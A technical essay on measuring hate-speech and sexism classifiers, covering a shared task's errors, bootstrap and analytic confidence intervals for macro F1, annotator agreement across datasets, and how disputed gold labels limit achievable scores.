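Of the 100 posts that all ten systems missed, 41 were animosity, 34 derogation, 16 prejudiced discussion and 9 threats. Kirk and colleagues expected this, since animosity is often implicit and threats are usually explicit. But the categories differ in size, and the missed posts made up 17 percent of the prejudiced discussion, 12 percent of the animosity, 10 percent of the threats and 7 percent of the derogation. Threats were therefore no easier to detect than derogation, although nine missed threats are too few to support a firm conclusion.

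Two of the organisers then read 100 of the 162 posts. They judged 76 to be real mistakes by the systems, 52 of them missed sexism and 24 false alarms. The missed posts included jokes, irony, slang and remarks that sounded like praise. The false alarms included posts defending women and neutral descriptions of men's groups.

The other 24 were annotation errors. Annotators had labelled 17 sexist posts as harmless and 7 harmless posts as sexist. They had particular trouble telling criticism of one woman from a claim about women in general. The organisers described 9 of the 24 errors as possible grey areas, where more context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines could change the label.

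If the unread posts were similar, about 39 of the 162, or 1 percent of the test set, had a wrong gold label. That would be a minimum, since the organisers didn't look for wrong labels that some of the top systems had matched. They inspected only the binary labels.

At the subcategory level, systems notably confused descriptive attacks with gender stereotypes, which both generalise about women, though only the first are openly negative. They also confused aggressive attacks with casual slurs, which share a vocabulary. The guidelines give "Stop being such a little bitch" as an example of the casual use, and a system has to work out that the speaker is not attacking women. Each pair has one subcategory in derogation and one in animosity, so merging the 11 subcategories into four categories doesn't remove the problem. Systems also often mistook derogation and animosity for each other in the four-category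 task.

Wrong predictions were most often descriptive attacks, the largest subcategory, and least often condescending advice, the smallest. The organisers say they can't confirm whether the confusion comes from this imbalance or from the categories themselves. They chose not to balance the dataset because kinds of sexism also differ in frequency online, and they suggest that others test the effect of balancing.

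Similarity explains why systems mix up aggressive attacks and casual slurs better than imbalance does, because the two classes are nearly the same size, with 673 and 637 posts in the training set and 192 and 182 in the test set. For condescending advice, which has 47 training posts against 717 for descriptive attacks, imbalance and similarity both remain possible explanations.

People also find the subcategories hard. Before the main labelling, the organisers tested their trained annotators on 200 comments with known labels. The majority vote was right on 96 percent of them at the binary level. On the 57 sexist comments, it was right about the category 84 percent of the time and the subcategory 72 percent. Untrained crowdworkers were right about the category 28 percent of the time and the subcategory 14 percent.

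*Explaining Matters* (Khan, Jhumka and Pergola, 2025) examines the individual annotations. Its percentages for each subcategory imply that the three annotators agreed on the subcategory of about 171 of the 970 sexist test posts (18 percent) and gave three different answers on about 344 (35 percent). They never all agreed on a threat of harm, a backhanded compliment or a piece of condescending advice, and they gave three different answers on 15 of the 18 backhanded compliments. For 94 of the 970 posts, none of the three annotators had picked the gold subcategory.

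A detector that scores 0.56 against these labels may therefore be closer to a careful human reader than you would expect from its score. The expert rulings may well be right, but the experts were often choosing among several labels that trained annotators had given the same text.

### Small classes and confidence intervals

The four smallest subcategories contain 69 of the 970 test posts (7 percent) but have 36 percent of the weight in the macro F1.

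The smallest class, condescending advice, has 14 posts. If a detector uses this label 14 times and gets 5 right, its F1 for the class is 10 ÷ 28 = 0.36. If it gets 7 right, F1 is 14 ÷ 28 = 0.50. Macro F1 is the average over 11 classes, so this difference raises it by 0.013. First and second place in the contest were 0.012 apart (0.5606 and 0.5487), so two posts could have changed the winner.

A confidence interval shows how much a score might move if researchers drew another test set from the same source. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the usual method for F1, the bootstrap, which also works for macro F1:

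1. Draw 970 posts at random from the 970 test posts, putting each one back before the next draw. Some posts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute macro F1 on this new sample.
3. Repeat the first two steps 1,000 times or more.
4. Sort the results. With 1,000 of them, the 25th and the 975th are the ends of a 95 percent interval.

In most of these samples, the number of condescending-advice posts will fall between 7 and 21, and the macro F1 moves with it.

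This simple version is unreliable for rare classes. Anglin simulated classifiers for a class that makes up a tenth of all texts. With 30 to 100 texts, the 95 percent interval rarely contained the true F1 even 90 percent of the time, and with 100 to 300 texts it often still contained it less than 95 percent of the time. Fourteen posts in the rare class correspond to 140 texts in that simulation. Her remedy is to add one imaginary true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative before resampling, which brought coverage close to 95 percent in almost every condition.

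The Wilson interval gives a range of uncertainty for recall, which for 7 correct out of 14 is 0.27 to 0.73. Anglin calculates that a researcher needs 78 posts of a class to estimate a recall of 0.70 to within 0.10. The sexism dataset has only 68 examples of condescending advice among its 20,000 comments, across the training, development and test sets.

Researchers can also calculate an interval for macro F1 directly from the confusion matrix. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, treat the cells as counts from random draws and approximate how the score varies with them:

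variance = 2 ÷ (n × r²) × [ sum over classes of (Fᵢ × eᵢ ÷ sᵢ²) × (eᵢ ÷ sᵢ + Fᵢ ÷ 2) + sum over pairs i ≠ j of mᵢⱼ × Fᵢ × Fⱼ ÷ (sᵢ × sⱼ) ]

Here n is the number of posts, r is the number of classes and Fᵢ is the F1 of class i. The term sᵢ is class i's share of the gold labels plus its share of the detector's answers, eᵢ is the share of posts wrongly put into or left out of class i, and mᵢⱼ is the share of posts with gold label i and answer j. The interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

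For the invented set of 700 insults, 250 identity attacks and 50 threats, macro F1 is 0.69, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.74. Uncertainty in the F1 for threats accounts for 82 percent of the variance in macro F1. Collecting more threats would therefore narrow the interval, but collecting more insults would barely change it.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the sexism contest. If a detector uses the condescending-advice label 14 times and is right 5 times, that class alone adds an uncertainty of about ±0.02 to macro F1. The gap between first and second place is smaller than that, and the other ten classes add more uncertainty.

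The approximation also gets worse as classes shrink. Takahashi and colleagues simulated a three-class test in which two classes each made up a tenth of the items and the classifier classified both poorly. Their 95 percent interval contained the true macro F1 in 79 percent of trials with 25 items, 91 percent with 100 and 94 percent with 500. In a taxonomy with many categories, a test set of nearly a thousand posts can have only 14 of one kind, though Takahashi and colleagues consider small samples unlikely in typical applications.

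To compare two detectors, it is better to compute a confidence interval for the difference in their scores. Both classify the same posts, so a hard sample lowers both scores. A paired bootstrap scores both detectors on each resample and records the difference. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), on sexism in Arabic dialects, used 2,000 resamples to compare two prompts for the language model GPT-5.6 Terra. One contained the definition of sexism that the annotators had used, and the other contained a gender-neutral definition. The annotators' definition raised macro F1 by 0.036 without examples in the prompt and by 0.025 with them, and both intervals excluded zero. That was a binary task, and its error counts imply about 570 sexist posts in the test set. A difference of 0.025 is much harder to establish when a third of the score depends on 69 posts.

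All these intervals leave out two sources of error. People who write several posts tend to repeat their phrasing, which makes the posts less informative than the same number from different authors. Kirk and colleagues stored no user information, for privacy reasons, so nobody can correct for this in their data. The intervals are also calculated as if every gold label were correct.

### Scores on the same data since 2023

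Researchers have continued to use the sexism dataset, and the best scores have risen at all three levels.

To address the shortage of examples, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write three variations of each training post in the five rarest subcategories, with the definition of the subcategory in the prompt. They trained three models on the enlarged set and combined their predictions by vote, with Mistral-7B, one of the three, breaking ties. This system scored 0.60 on the 11 subcategories. It scored 0.52 without the synthetic posts and 0.56 when the prompt left out the definitions. It also scored 0.56 when GPT-4o wrote variations for all 11 subcategories, with definitions in the prompt.

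More and clearer training examples for rare classes therefore help, so the detectors were partly responsible for the 2023 scores. But the size of the gain is uncertain. The paper reports eight more correct answers on condescending advice. If the system uses that label about 14 times, these eight posts add 0.05 to macro F1, more than its 0.04 lead over the 2023 winner. The paper also justifies its choice of tie-breaker by test-phase scores, which were 0.588, 0.590 and 0.602 for the three candidates. Because it picked the highest of these, some of the result is due to luck.

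Alajmi and Pergola (2025), in *When in Doubt, Consult*, tested large language models with a simple prompt and no training on the dataset. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 0.73, 0.45 and 0.34 at the three levels. Its binary score is worse than those of at least three quarters of the systems in the 2023 contest, and its subcategory score is above the bottom quarter but below the median. Stronger models have appeared since, but in this test general ability did not make up for not having learned how these annotators applied the labels.

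Their own system starts with a small language model trained on the dataset. When that model's confidence is low, a larger language model generates arguments about the post in six roles, including a linguist, a lawyer and a victim of sexism. A third model then classifies the post based on those arguments.

| | Sexist or not | 4 categories | 11 subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best contest result, 2023 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
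| GPT-5.2, simple prompt | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Khan and colleagues, synthetic posts with definitions | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Alajmi and Pergola, debate for unsure cases | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Scores have improved most on the binary task, where the gap to a perfect score fell by more than a third, from 0.13 to 0.08. The gap barely changed on the four categories and fell by about a tenth on the 11 subcategories, from 0.44 to 0.40.

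Adding the debate to Alajmi and Pergola's small model raised its macro F1 on the subcategories by 0.17. They also report the F1 of every subcategory, which shows where the improvement came from.

| Subcategory | Test posts | F1, small model alone | F1, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backhanded compliments | 18 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Condescending advice | 14 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Mean of the other nine | 938 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
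| Macro F1 | 970 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Two subcategories with 32 posts between them account for 0.14 of the 0.17 gain in macro F1. The system's performance hardly changed on the other 97 percent of the posts, so macro F1 alone overstates how much the debate improved its ability to name kinds of sexism.

An F1 of 0.97 on 18 posts means that the system found all 18 and raised one false alarm. On condescending advice, it found all 14 posts and raised two false alarms. Both scores are surprising because the three human annotators had not agreed unanimously on any of these 32 posts. The debate may have reconstructed the experts' reasoning. The labels have also been public since 2023, so they could have been in the language models' training data.

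The debate lowered the system's F1 for recognising support for the mistreatment of individual women from 0.41 to 0.19. Alajmi and Pergola explain that this subcategory depends on a fine distinction between blaming a victim and neutrally describing a risk. The small model had learned from the training data how the annotators drew that distinction, and the debate introduced other readings. If they are right, some of the lost points reflect defensible answers that didn't match the dataset's conventions.

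### Polarization in 22 languages

A newer contest, *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026), repeats the three-level design on a much larger scale, with more than 110,000 posts in 22 languages. It tested the detection of polarization, meaning sharp hostility between social or political groups. Systems first decided whether a post was polarized, then named its type (political, racial or ethnic, religious, gender or sexual, or other) and its rhetorical form, such as stereotyping, vilification or dehumanisation. A post could have several types and several forms. The third level, rhetorical form, covered 18 of the languages.

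The best macro F1 in each language usually fell from the first level to the second, and often again at the third:

| Language | Polarized or not | 5 types | 6 rhetorical forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| English | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Chinese | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Urdu | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

These top scores come from different teams, but the scores of single systems fall in the same way. *Lingo_Research_Group at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) reports that one prompted language model, Google's Gemma3-27B, averaged 0.76, 0.59 and 0.44 across the languages at each of the three levels.

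In Urdu, finer classes did not lower the score, and the reason more likely lies in the posts or their labels than in the systems used. Naseem and colleagues assume that the methods of two leading teams suit Hindi, Nepali and Urdu particularly well, but their own much simpler baseline also did no worse at the finer levels in Urdu, scoring 0.74, 0.74 and 0.77.

One possible explanation for the Urdu scores is that rhetorical forms are common in the Urdu data, since flagging every post earns a high F1 on a common label. If each form occurred in 70 percent of the posts, a detector that flagged every post would score 0.82. The scores alone can't show whether the systems recognise the forms well or the forms are simply common.

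The same type of polarization can also be easy to detect in one language and hard in another. Overall, the participating systems correctly identified 24 percent of gender or sexual polarization in Amharic and 83 percent in Chinese. For religious polarization, they identified 37 percent in Telugu and 91 percent in Hindi. The organisers wrote one set of guidelines and adapted it to each language, so a low score for a type doesn't necessarily mean its definition is at fault everywhere.

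Annotator agreement doesn't predict which languages score badly, at least on the binary task. In Burmese, Fleiss' kappa was only 0.13, but the best system reached a macro F1 of 0.89. In Khmer, kappa was 0.83 and the best system reached 0.77. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, and the languages differ in their sources, annotators and number of annotators per post, so comparing languages can't isolate the effect of disagreement.

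## Annotation studies: how often people agree on the subcategory

In the sexism contest, all three annotators chose the same subcategory for only 18 percent of the sexist test posts. In studies of other datasets, agreement on the kind of harm ranges from barely above chance to fairly high. The differences come from the annotators' training, the judgments the labels require, and partly the agreement coefficient itself.

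### Crowdworkers

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) paid 17,280 people in the United States, far more than the other studies recruited, to rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Anyone who found a comment at least slightly toxic also ticked one or more of five reasons: insult, identity attack, profanity, threat and sexual harassment.

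When all five raters found a comment toxic, they ticked exactly the same reasons in only 0.4 percent of cases. Across groups of five raters, the median Fleiss' kappa for the choice of reasons was 0.10, and the highest was 0.57.

The raters were probably less confused than these figures suggest. Five boxes allow 31 combinations, and someone who ticked "insult" counts as disagreeing with someone who ticked "insult" and "profanity". If the raters had been unanimous on each box a third of the time, independently of the other boxes, all five boxes would have matched in 0.4 percent of cases (one third to the fifth power). Kumar and colleagues also deliberately picked many comments from the range where a pilot had shown the most disagreement. But the raters had instructions on how to tell the categories apart, so the low kappa isn't just a result of missing definitions.

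In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) studied implicit hate, which attacks a group through coded or indirect language, in tweets from American hate groups and their followers. Three crowdworkers first labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hateful, and all three agreed on 45.6 percent of the tweets. The researchers considered the six subcategories of implicit hate too subtle for these workers, so they hired three research assistants to label them.

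### Trained annotators

The assistants chose among white grievance, incitement to violence, inferiority language, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, threats and intimidation, "other" and "not hate". They practised on seven small batches and discussed their disagreements after each one. On the next 150 tweets, Fleiss' kappa was 0.61. Each assistant then labelled a separate part of the data, and kappa was 0.55 in a check on 150 tweets halfway through. With samples this small, the drop may be due to chance.

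So most gold labels in this dataset were chosen by one assistant, and nobody knows which of them the other two would have disputed. Of the 4,909 tweets that the crowd had called implicit hate, the assistants also marked 756 (15 percent) as not hateful.

*Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues, 2020) uses 20,000 tweets from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, labelled by 26 annotators. All of them had at least four weeks of training on an earlier hate speech project. Two people labelled each tweet, each choosing one of five categories. On average, a pair agreed on 78 percent of its tweets.

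| Category | Share of tweets | Average Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67.6% | 0.64 |
| Hostility against an East Asian entity | 19.5% | 0.53 |
| Criticism of an East Asian entity | 7.2% | 0.27 |
| Discussion of East Asian prejudice | 5.1% | 0.46 |
| Counter speech | 0.6% | 0.33 |
| All five | 100% | 0.54 |

When Vidgen and colleagues merged counter speech, which condemns prejudice, with discussion, which only talks about it, kappa for the combined category was 0.50, higher than for either alone. Annotators could apparently recognise tweets about prejudice better than they could tell whether those tweets condemned it. Most of the merged category had been "discussion", though, so the gain in kappa for the typical tweet was only 0.04.

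Annotators had more trouble separating criticism from hostility. In the researchers' example, a tweet saying that the Chinese Communist Party hid information is criticism, but "It's just like the CCP to hide information" is hostility. Merging the two categories would presumably have raised agreement as well. Vidgen and colleagues kept them apart to protect legitimate criticism of governments, so low agreement alone is not enough reason to drop a distinction.

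Two studies from 2026 found similar or lower agreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers sorted 540,000 tweets from a single day into hateful, offensive and neutral, following Twitter's own policy. Three people labelled each tweet. Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish.

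In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked annotators a chain of questions about Reddit comments in six languages. Three people labelled each comment and could read the surrounding thread. Kappa averaged 0.42 on whether a comment was potentially toxic. Where all three agreed that a comment had a toxic implication, kappa was 0.24 for the type of implication, such as bad behaviour, a bad inherent quality or dehumanisation. It was 0.03 for whether the implication was a stereotype.

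### Finer labels with higher agreement

Other datasets from 2026 don't follow the pattern that the ToxiREX figures suggest, in which more detailed labels bring more disagreement. *MexHat* (Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante, 2026) describes 1,378 one-minute video clips in Mexican Spanish, each labelled by two people. The coarse labels were no negative content, offensive and hate speech. The finer ones divided hate speech by its target: ethnicity, nationality or race; women and LGBTQ+ people; and all others.

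| Dataset | Coarse label | Kappa | Finer label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante | 3 classes | 0.42 | 5 classes | 0.51 |
| Tonneau and colleagues, average of 8 languages | Hateful, offensive or neutral | 0.47 | Violent or non-violent hate | 0.67 |
| Schouten and colleagues, average of 6 languages | Potentially toxic or not | 0.42 | Type of implication | 0.24 |

In the first two rows, the finer question is more concrete than the coarse one. Viewers can usually tell which group a speaker is attacking, and readers can recognise an explicit call for violence from the words, but whether a clip or a tweet is offensive is a matter of degree. In MexHat, annotators most often disagreed about whether an item had no negative content or offensive content, and the finer labels did not change that boundary.

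Kappa can also rise on subcategories because of how it is calculated. Splitting a class cannot raise raw agreement, because two people who choose the same subcategory have also chosen the same category, but it lowers the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators agree on 80 percent of clips and each labels half of them hateful. Chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. If they then divide the hateful clips into two equally common kinds and never confuse the two, raw agreement stays at 0.80, chance agreement falls to 0.375 and kappa rises to 0.68. If confusion between the two kinds lowered raw agreement to 0.75, kappa would still be 0.60.

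For MexHat, Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante used a linear kappa, which penalizes a disagreement more when the numbers assigned to the two classes are further apart. That makes sense for harmless, offensive and hateful content, but kinds of hate have no natural order, so the kappa for the finer labels depends partly on how the classes were numbered. The result shows that finer labels needn't lower kappa, but it is weak evidence that annotators found the finer task easier.

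Tonneau and colleagues' annotators judged violence only in tweets that a majority had already called hateful, which removed many of the hardest cases. In their separate samples from four English-speaking countries, the order was reversed, with average agreement of 0.57 for the three classes and 0.49 for violent versus non-violent hate.

### What an agreement coefficient cannot show

Like F1, kappa depends on prevalence. Suppose two annotators each recognise 80 percent of threats, mistake 5 percent of other posts for threats, and make their errors independently.

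| Share of posts that are threats | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 |

The annotators are equally good in all three rows. When threats are rare, chance agreement is already high, so a few false alarms lower kappa sharply. Tonneau and colleagues found raw agreement above 97 percent for both scams and adult content, but the average kappa across languages was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. They attribute the lower kappa to scams being both rare and harder to label consistently. A dataset that researchers enriched with abuse will therefore tend to have a higher kappa than a random sample, even if the annotators are no better.

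Vidgen and colleagues published counts that show this for specific kinds of harm. For the 2,339 tweets that both annotators called hostile, each annotator also noted whether the tweet contained a threat, dehumanising language or abuse of an individual. The counts are enough to calculate raw agreement, kappa and F1.

| Kind of hostility | Both said yes | Only one said yes | Both said no | Raw agreement | Kappa | F1 between annotators |
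|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 99 | 251 | 1,989 | 89% | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Abuse of an individual | 58 | 131 | 2,150 | 94% | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Dehumanising language | 12 | 57 | 2,270 | 98% | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The last column gives the F1 of one annotator's answers, scored against the other's as gold labels. F1 ignores the many tweets that neither annotator flagged. Dehumanising language has the highest raw agreement but the lowest kappa and F1. When one annotator saw it in a tweet, the other usually did not, although the codebook required such language to be literal and clearly identifiable.

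Criticism was more common than discussion of prejudice in the same dataset, yet its kappa was much lower, so its overlap with hostility is a likelier cause of the low agreement than its prevalence.

An average can also hide large differences between annotators. Among the pairs who labelled the East Asian data, overall kappa ranged from 0.36 to 0.66. High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because annotators who settle their disagreements together during training may learn the same misreading. A low kappa doesn't show why annotators disagree.

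### Six causes of disagreement

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) divides disagreement into a part that shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time, and a part that remains because people hold different views. This suggests a general way to separate the two, by giving annotators more help and seeing what disagreement is left.

Schouten and colleagues selected 47 English comments for which the annotators had agreed on the opening questions, including whether there was a toxic implication. The annotators then reviewed their answers while seeing one another's choices, corrected their mistakes and sorted the remaining disagreements by cause.

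| Result | Type of implication | Whole implication |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer from the start | 38% | 4% |
| Same answer once mistakes were corrected | 11% | 6% |
| Different answers, all of them correct | 23% | 32% |
| Different answers, each from a valid reading | 15% | 36% |
| Disagreement not resolved | 13% | 22% |

(Comments with several causes are counted in the lowest row that fits.) Full agreement on the whole implication is so rare because it combines all the answers about one comment, including whom it concerns and when. Mistakes alone explained few of the disagreements, but the annotators were judging their own answers and may have been generous. The sample was also small enough that each comment counts for about two percentage points. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) cites an earlier study that also found that disagreements about offensive language came mainly from subjectivity,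 not carelessness.

Researchers can find careless annotators by planting posts with known answers. Tonneau and colleagues hid four in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back if the annotator missed any. Researchers can also look for mistakes by rereading posts where a detector disagreed with the gold label. Vidgen and colleagues did this for 340 tweets and decided that in 58 of them (17 percent) the detector's answer fitted the guidelines better. The error rate across the whole dataset is probably far lower, because they reread only tweets where the two differed. A third method is to ask the same person to label a post twice, although Zhang and colleagues point out that people's views change over time, so a new answer isn't always a correction.

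Annotators may disagree about a post because they lack the rest of the conversation or the local knowledge needed to understand it. The direct test is to have comparable groups label the same posts with and without that information. Tonneau and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.42 for English tweets from anywhere and 0.64 for tweets from the United States. Posts from a single country may be easier to judge, but different people labelled the two samples and the mix of tweets differed, so this comparison can't show whether that explains the gap.

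When definitions overlap, disagreements cluster in particular pairs of categories and persist after training. A table of the labels annotators swap will show these pairs, and recomputing kappa after merging them, as Vidgen and colleagues did, shows how much the distinction lowers agreement. In a pilot for *Counter with Evidence!* (2026), annotators sorting 500 hateful texts often disagreed about whether a text was a stereotype or misinformation. That disagreement couldn't arise in Latent Hatred, which puts the two in a single subcategory. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each label. These records would help distinguish overlapping guidelines, where annotators cite different rules for the same post, from vague ones, where they cite the same rule but choose different labels.

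A post can fit two categories even when their definitions don't overlap. One comment in ToxiREX discussed whether God was punishing Turkey with an earthquake and accused President Erdoğan of turning the country into an Islamic state. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks, two recorded Erdoğan's bad behaviour, and the annotators accepted both answers. Researchers can find such cases by allowing several labels, or by asking annotators whether they would also accept the label someone else chose. Vidgen and colleagues allowed only one label and ranked the categories, so a tweet containing both hostility and counter speech counted as hostility. This rule makes annotators more consistent, but a detector that names the other applicable category is still marked wrong.

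Two annotators may rank posts in the same order of severity but draw the line in different places. If one flags 30 posts as dehumanising and the other flags 10, nearly all of them among the 30, they probably understand the category in the same way but apply different thresholds. A severity scale makes this easier to see than a yes/no question. The annotators in *Counter with Evidence!* disagreed on where harsh criticism becomes dehumanising language, and *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) interprets the many disputes between "hateful" and "offensive" in another dataset, HateXplain, in the same way.

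Kumar and colleagues modelled how each of the raters' characteristics affected their answers, holding the others constant. The odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for other raters, and 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion was very important as for those to whom it was not. They were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of online abuse as for others, but lower for people who had only witnessed it. Background also affected the choice of subcategory. The odds of labelling a comment as a threat were 1.87 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for other raters, and 1.16 times as high for men as for women. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) linked age and personality to judgements of hate speech, but its 170 participants rated only one hateful post and one neutral one.

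A model like Kumar and colleagues' finds differences between groups across many posts. *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language* (Pavlopoulos and Likas, 2024) proposes a score for how polarised the ratings of a single post are. If the shares of the other ratings only fall with distance from the most common rating, opinion has one peak and the score is 0. If the shares rise again, the score is the largest rise from one rating to the next, divided by the share of the most common rating. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the judgements of 60 researchers who study polarised opinion.

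Suppose ten people rate a post from 1 to 5, with five 1s, one 2, one 4 and three 5s. The largest rise in share between neighboring ratings is 0.2, from 4 to 5. Dividing it by 0.5, the share of the most common rating, gives a score of 0.4. If the 4 and the 5s all came from women and the rest from men, each group alone would score 0, which suggests that gender explains the split. The method needs ordered ratings, so it can reveal opposing views on how toxic a post is, but not a split between "insult" and "threat", which have no order.

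### One definition or many judgements

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of handling disagreement between annotators. Researchers can train annotators to apply one definition regardless of their own views (prescriptive annotation), or collect annotators' own judgements and record the differences (descriptive annotation).

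The case for the prescriptive approach is that platforms have to enforce one policy and need detectors trained on it. Written guidelines also let outsiders see and criticise what the detectors are supposed to do. Disagreement becomes useful for quality control, because it means that either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the team can fix either problem.

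Röttger and colleagues tested how much guidelines help by randomly assigning 60 people to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

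The short definition did not improve agreement. Annotators who got it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal view. Sang and Stanton cite an earlier study in which annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.29. So when annotators get one sentence per subcategory, their labels probably reflect personal opinion, even if the dataset is called prescriptive.

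The experiment tested only a binary choice. No comparable trial in these studies shows that detailed guidelines would raise agreement on subcategories as much. Latent Hatred and the East Asian study suggest that it would stay lower, since both trained their annotators thoroughly and got kappas between 0.5 and 0.6. In the East Asian study, experts resolved the 4,478 disagreements and in 347 of them chose a category that neither annotator had picked, most often criticism where one annotator had said hostility and the other neutral. Röttger and colleagues accept that guidelines always leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement, and that someone has to decide whose definition goes into the guidelines. If the targets of abuse have no say in that decision, high agreement may only mean that the annotators consistently ignored their view.

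*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues for keeping annotators' differing labels. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that only one side can be right, when several labels may be plausible or even correct. Majority voting keeps only one label, and removing disputed posts wastes data and can make detectors worse. She urges researchers to release every annotator's labels and to stop testing models only against a single gold label. Kumar and colleagues' results support her argument, because if LGBTQ+ raters are more likely to see a threat and make up a small part of the pool, a majority vote will usually overrule them.

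Defenders of strict definitions can reply that a moderator must still decide whether to remove the post. Differences between annotators are also hard to interpret. Three or five annotators are not a representative sample, and Röttger and colleagues note that one study that recruited 641 people was able to ask them about only 15 posts. Some of the variation is carelessness, and Plank herself calls separating errors from real variation an important open challenge. For the same reason, Röttger and colleagues warn that when annotators give their own opinions, an agreement coefficient can at best measure how subjective the task is, not how good the data is.

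Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in itself and object mainly to datasets that don't commit to either surveying opinion or applying one rule. A team can also combine parts of both by training its annotators on a strict definition and publishing every individual label, as the organisers of the sexism contest did. A benchmark for detecting subcategories needs a definition that its annotators can apply, so the prescriptive approach suits it better, provided that the guidelines are detailed and the team measures agreement for each subcategory. Neither approach helps much with posts to which two labels apply. More training only teaches annotators which correct label to leave out, and split votes make a post that is both an insult and a threat look like one that annotators disagree about. The simplest solution for such posts is to let annotators choose both labels.

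## Derivations and simulations: how disputed labels move the score

The confusion matrix records only the gold label, not the vote behind it. Invented test sets help show how this affects macro F1, because whoever creates them chooses which posts are disputed and how good the detector is.

### The ceiling

Suppose a test set has 100 threats and 100 insults, and in each subcategory 60 posts are clear and 40 are disputed. Half of all annotators would call a disputed post a threat and half would call it an insult, and the team chose its gold label by coin flip. A detector labels all 120 clear posts correctly and calls half of the 80 disputed posts threats and the other half insults. Nothing in the text predicts the coin flips, so about half of its labels for the disputed posts match the gold labels.

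| | Clear posts matched | Disputed posts matched | Posts given this label | Support | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 60 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Insult | 60 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 0.80 |

Each F1 is 2 × 80 ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.80, so macro F1 is also 0.80. If the detector called all the disputed posts threats, it would get 0.83 on threats and 0.75 on insults, for a macro F1 of 0.79. Chance in the coin flips would move the score between about 0.76 and 0.84, but extra training could not raise the expected score above 0.80.

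More generally, if a share d of the posts in each subcategory is evenly disputed between two labels, the ceiling is 1 − d ÷ 2. With k equally plausible labels, it is 1 − d × (1 − 1 ÷ k), so if 40 percent of posts were disputed among three labels, the ceiling would be about 0.73.

A detector that mistook a fifth of the threats for insults, and a fifth of the insults for threats, would produce the same confusion matrix on a test set with no disputed posts, and the 0.80 would then be due to the detector's errors.

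A team can estimate the ceiling on its own data by rechecking a sample of labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when someone on the phone has finished talking, did this with 197 clips. The labels were right for 99.3 percent of the agreed clips and 93.5 percent of the disputed ones. Agreed clips made up 62.3 percent of the test set, so the estimated ceiling is 0.623 × 0.993 + 0.377 × 0.935, or 97.1 percent. The best model scored 86.1 percent, so label errors weren't what held it back. The estimate depends on one listener, who turned out to have made three wrong judgements. It also assumes that each clip has a right answer, which is less certain for a post that could be a threat or an insult.

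Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, show the effect with real labels. They collected about six new judgements per image for a set of handwritten digits and scored the same classifiers against the old labels and the new majority labels. Accuracy was identical under both sets of labels on the images where all the new annotators agreed. On the rest, it was about three points higher under the new labels.

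### Equal accuracy, different macro F1

Disputed labels can also change which detector looks best. In a second invented test set, 180 posts are clearly insults and 10 are clearly threats. Another 20 are disputed, and their gold labels are 10 insults and 10 threats. Three detectors get every clear post right and differ only in how they label the disputed ones.

| Answer on the 20 disputed posts | Accuracy | F1, insults | F1, threats | Macro F1 |
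|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "insult" | 0.95 | 0.974 | 0.667 | 0.82 |
| Random, half each | 0.95 | 0.974 | 0.750 | 0.86 |
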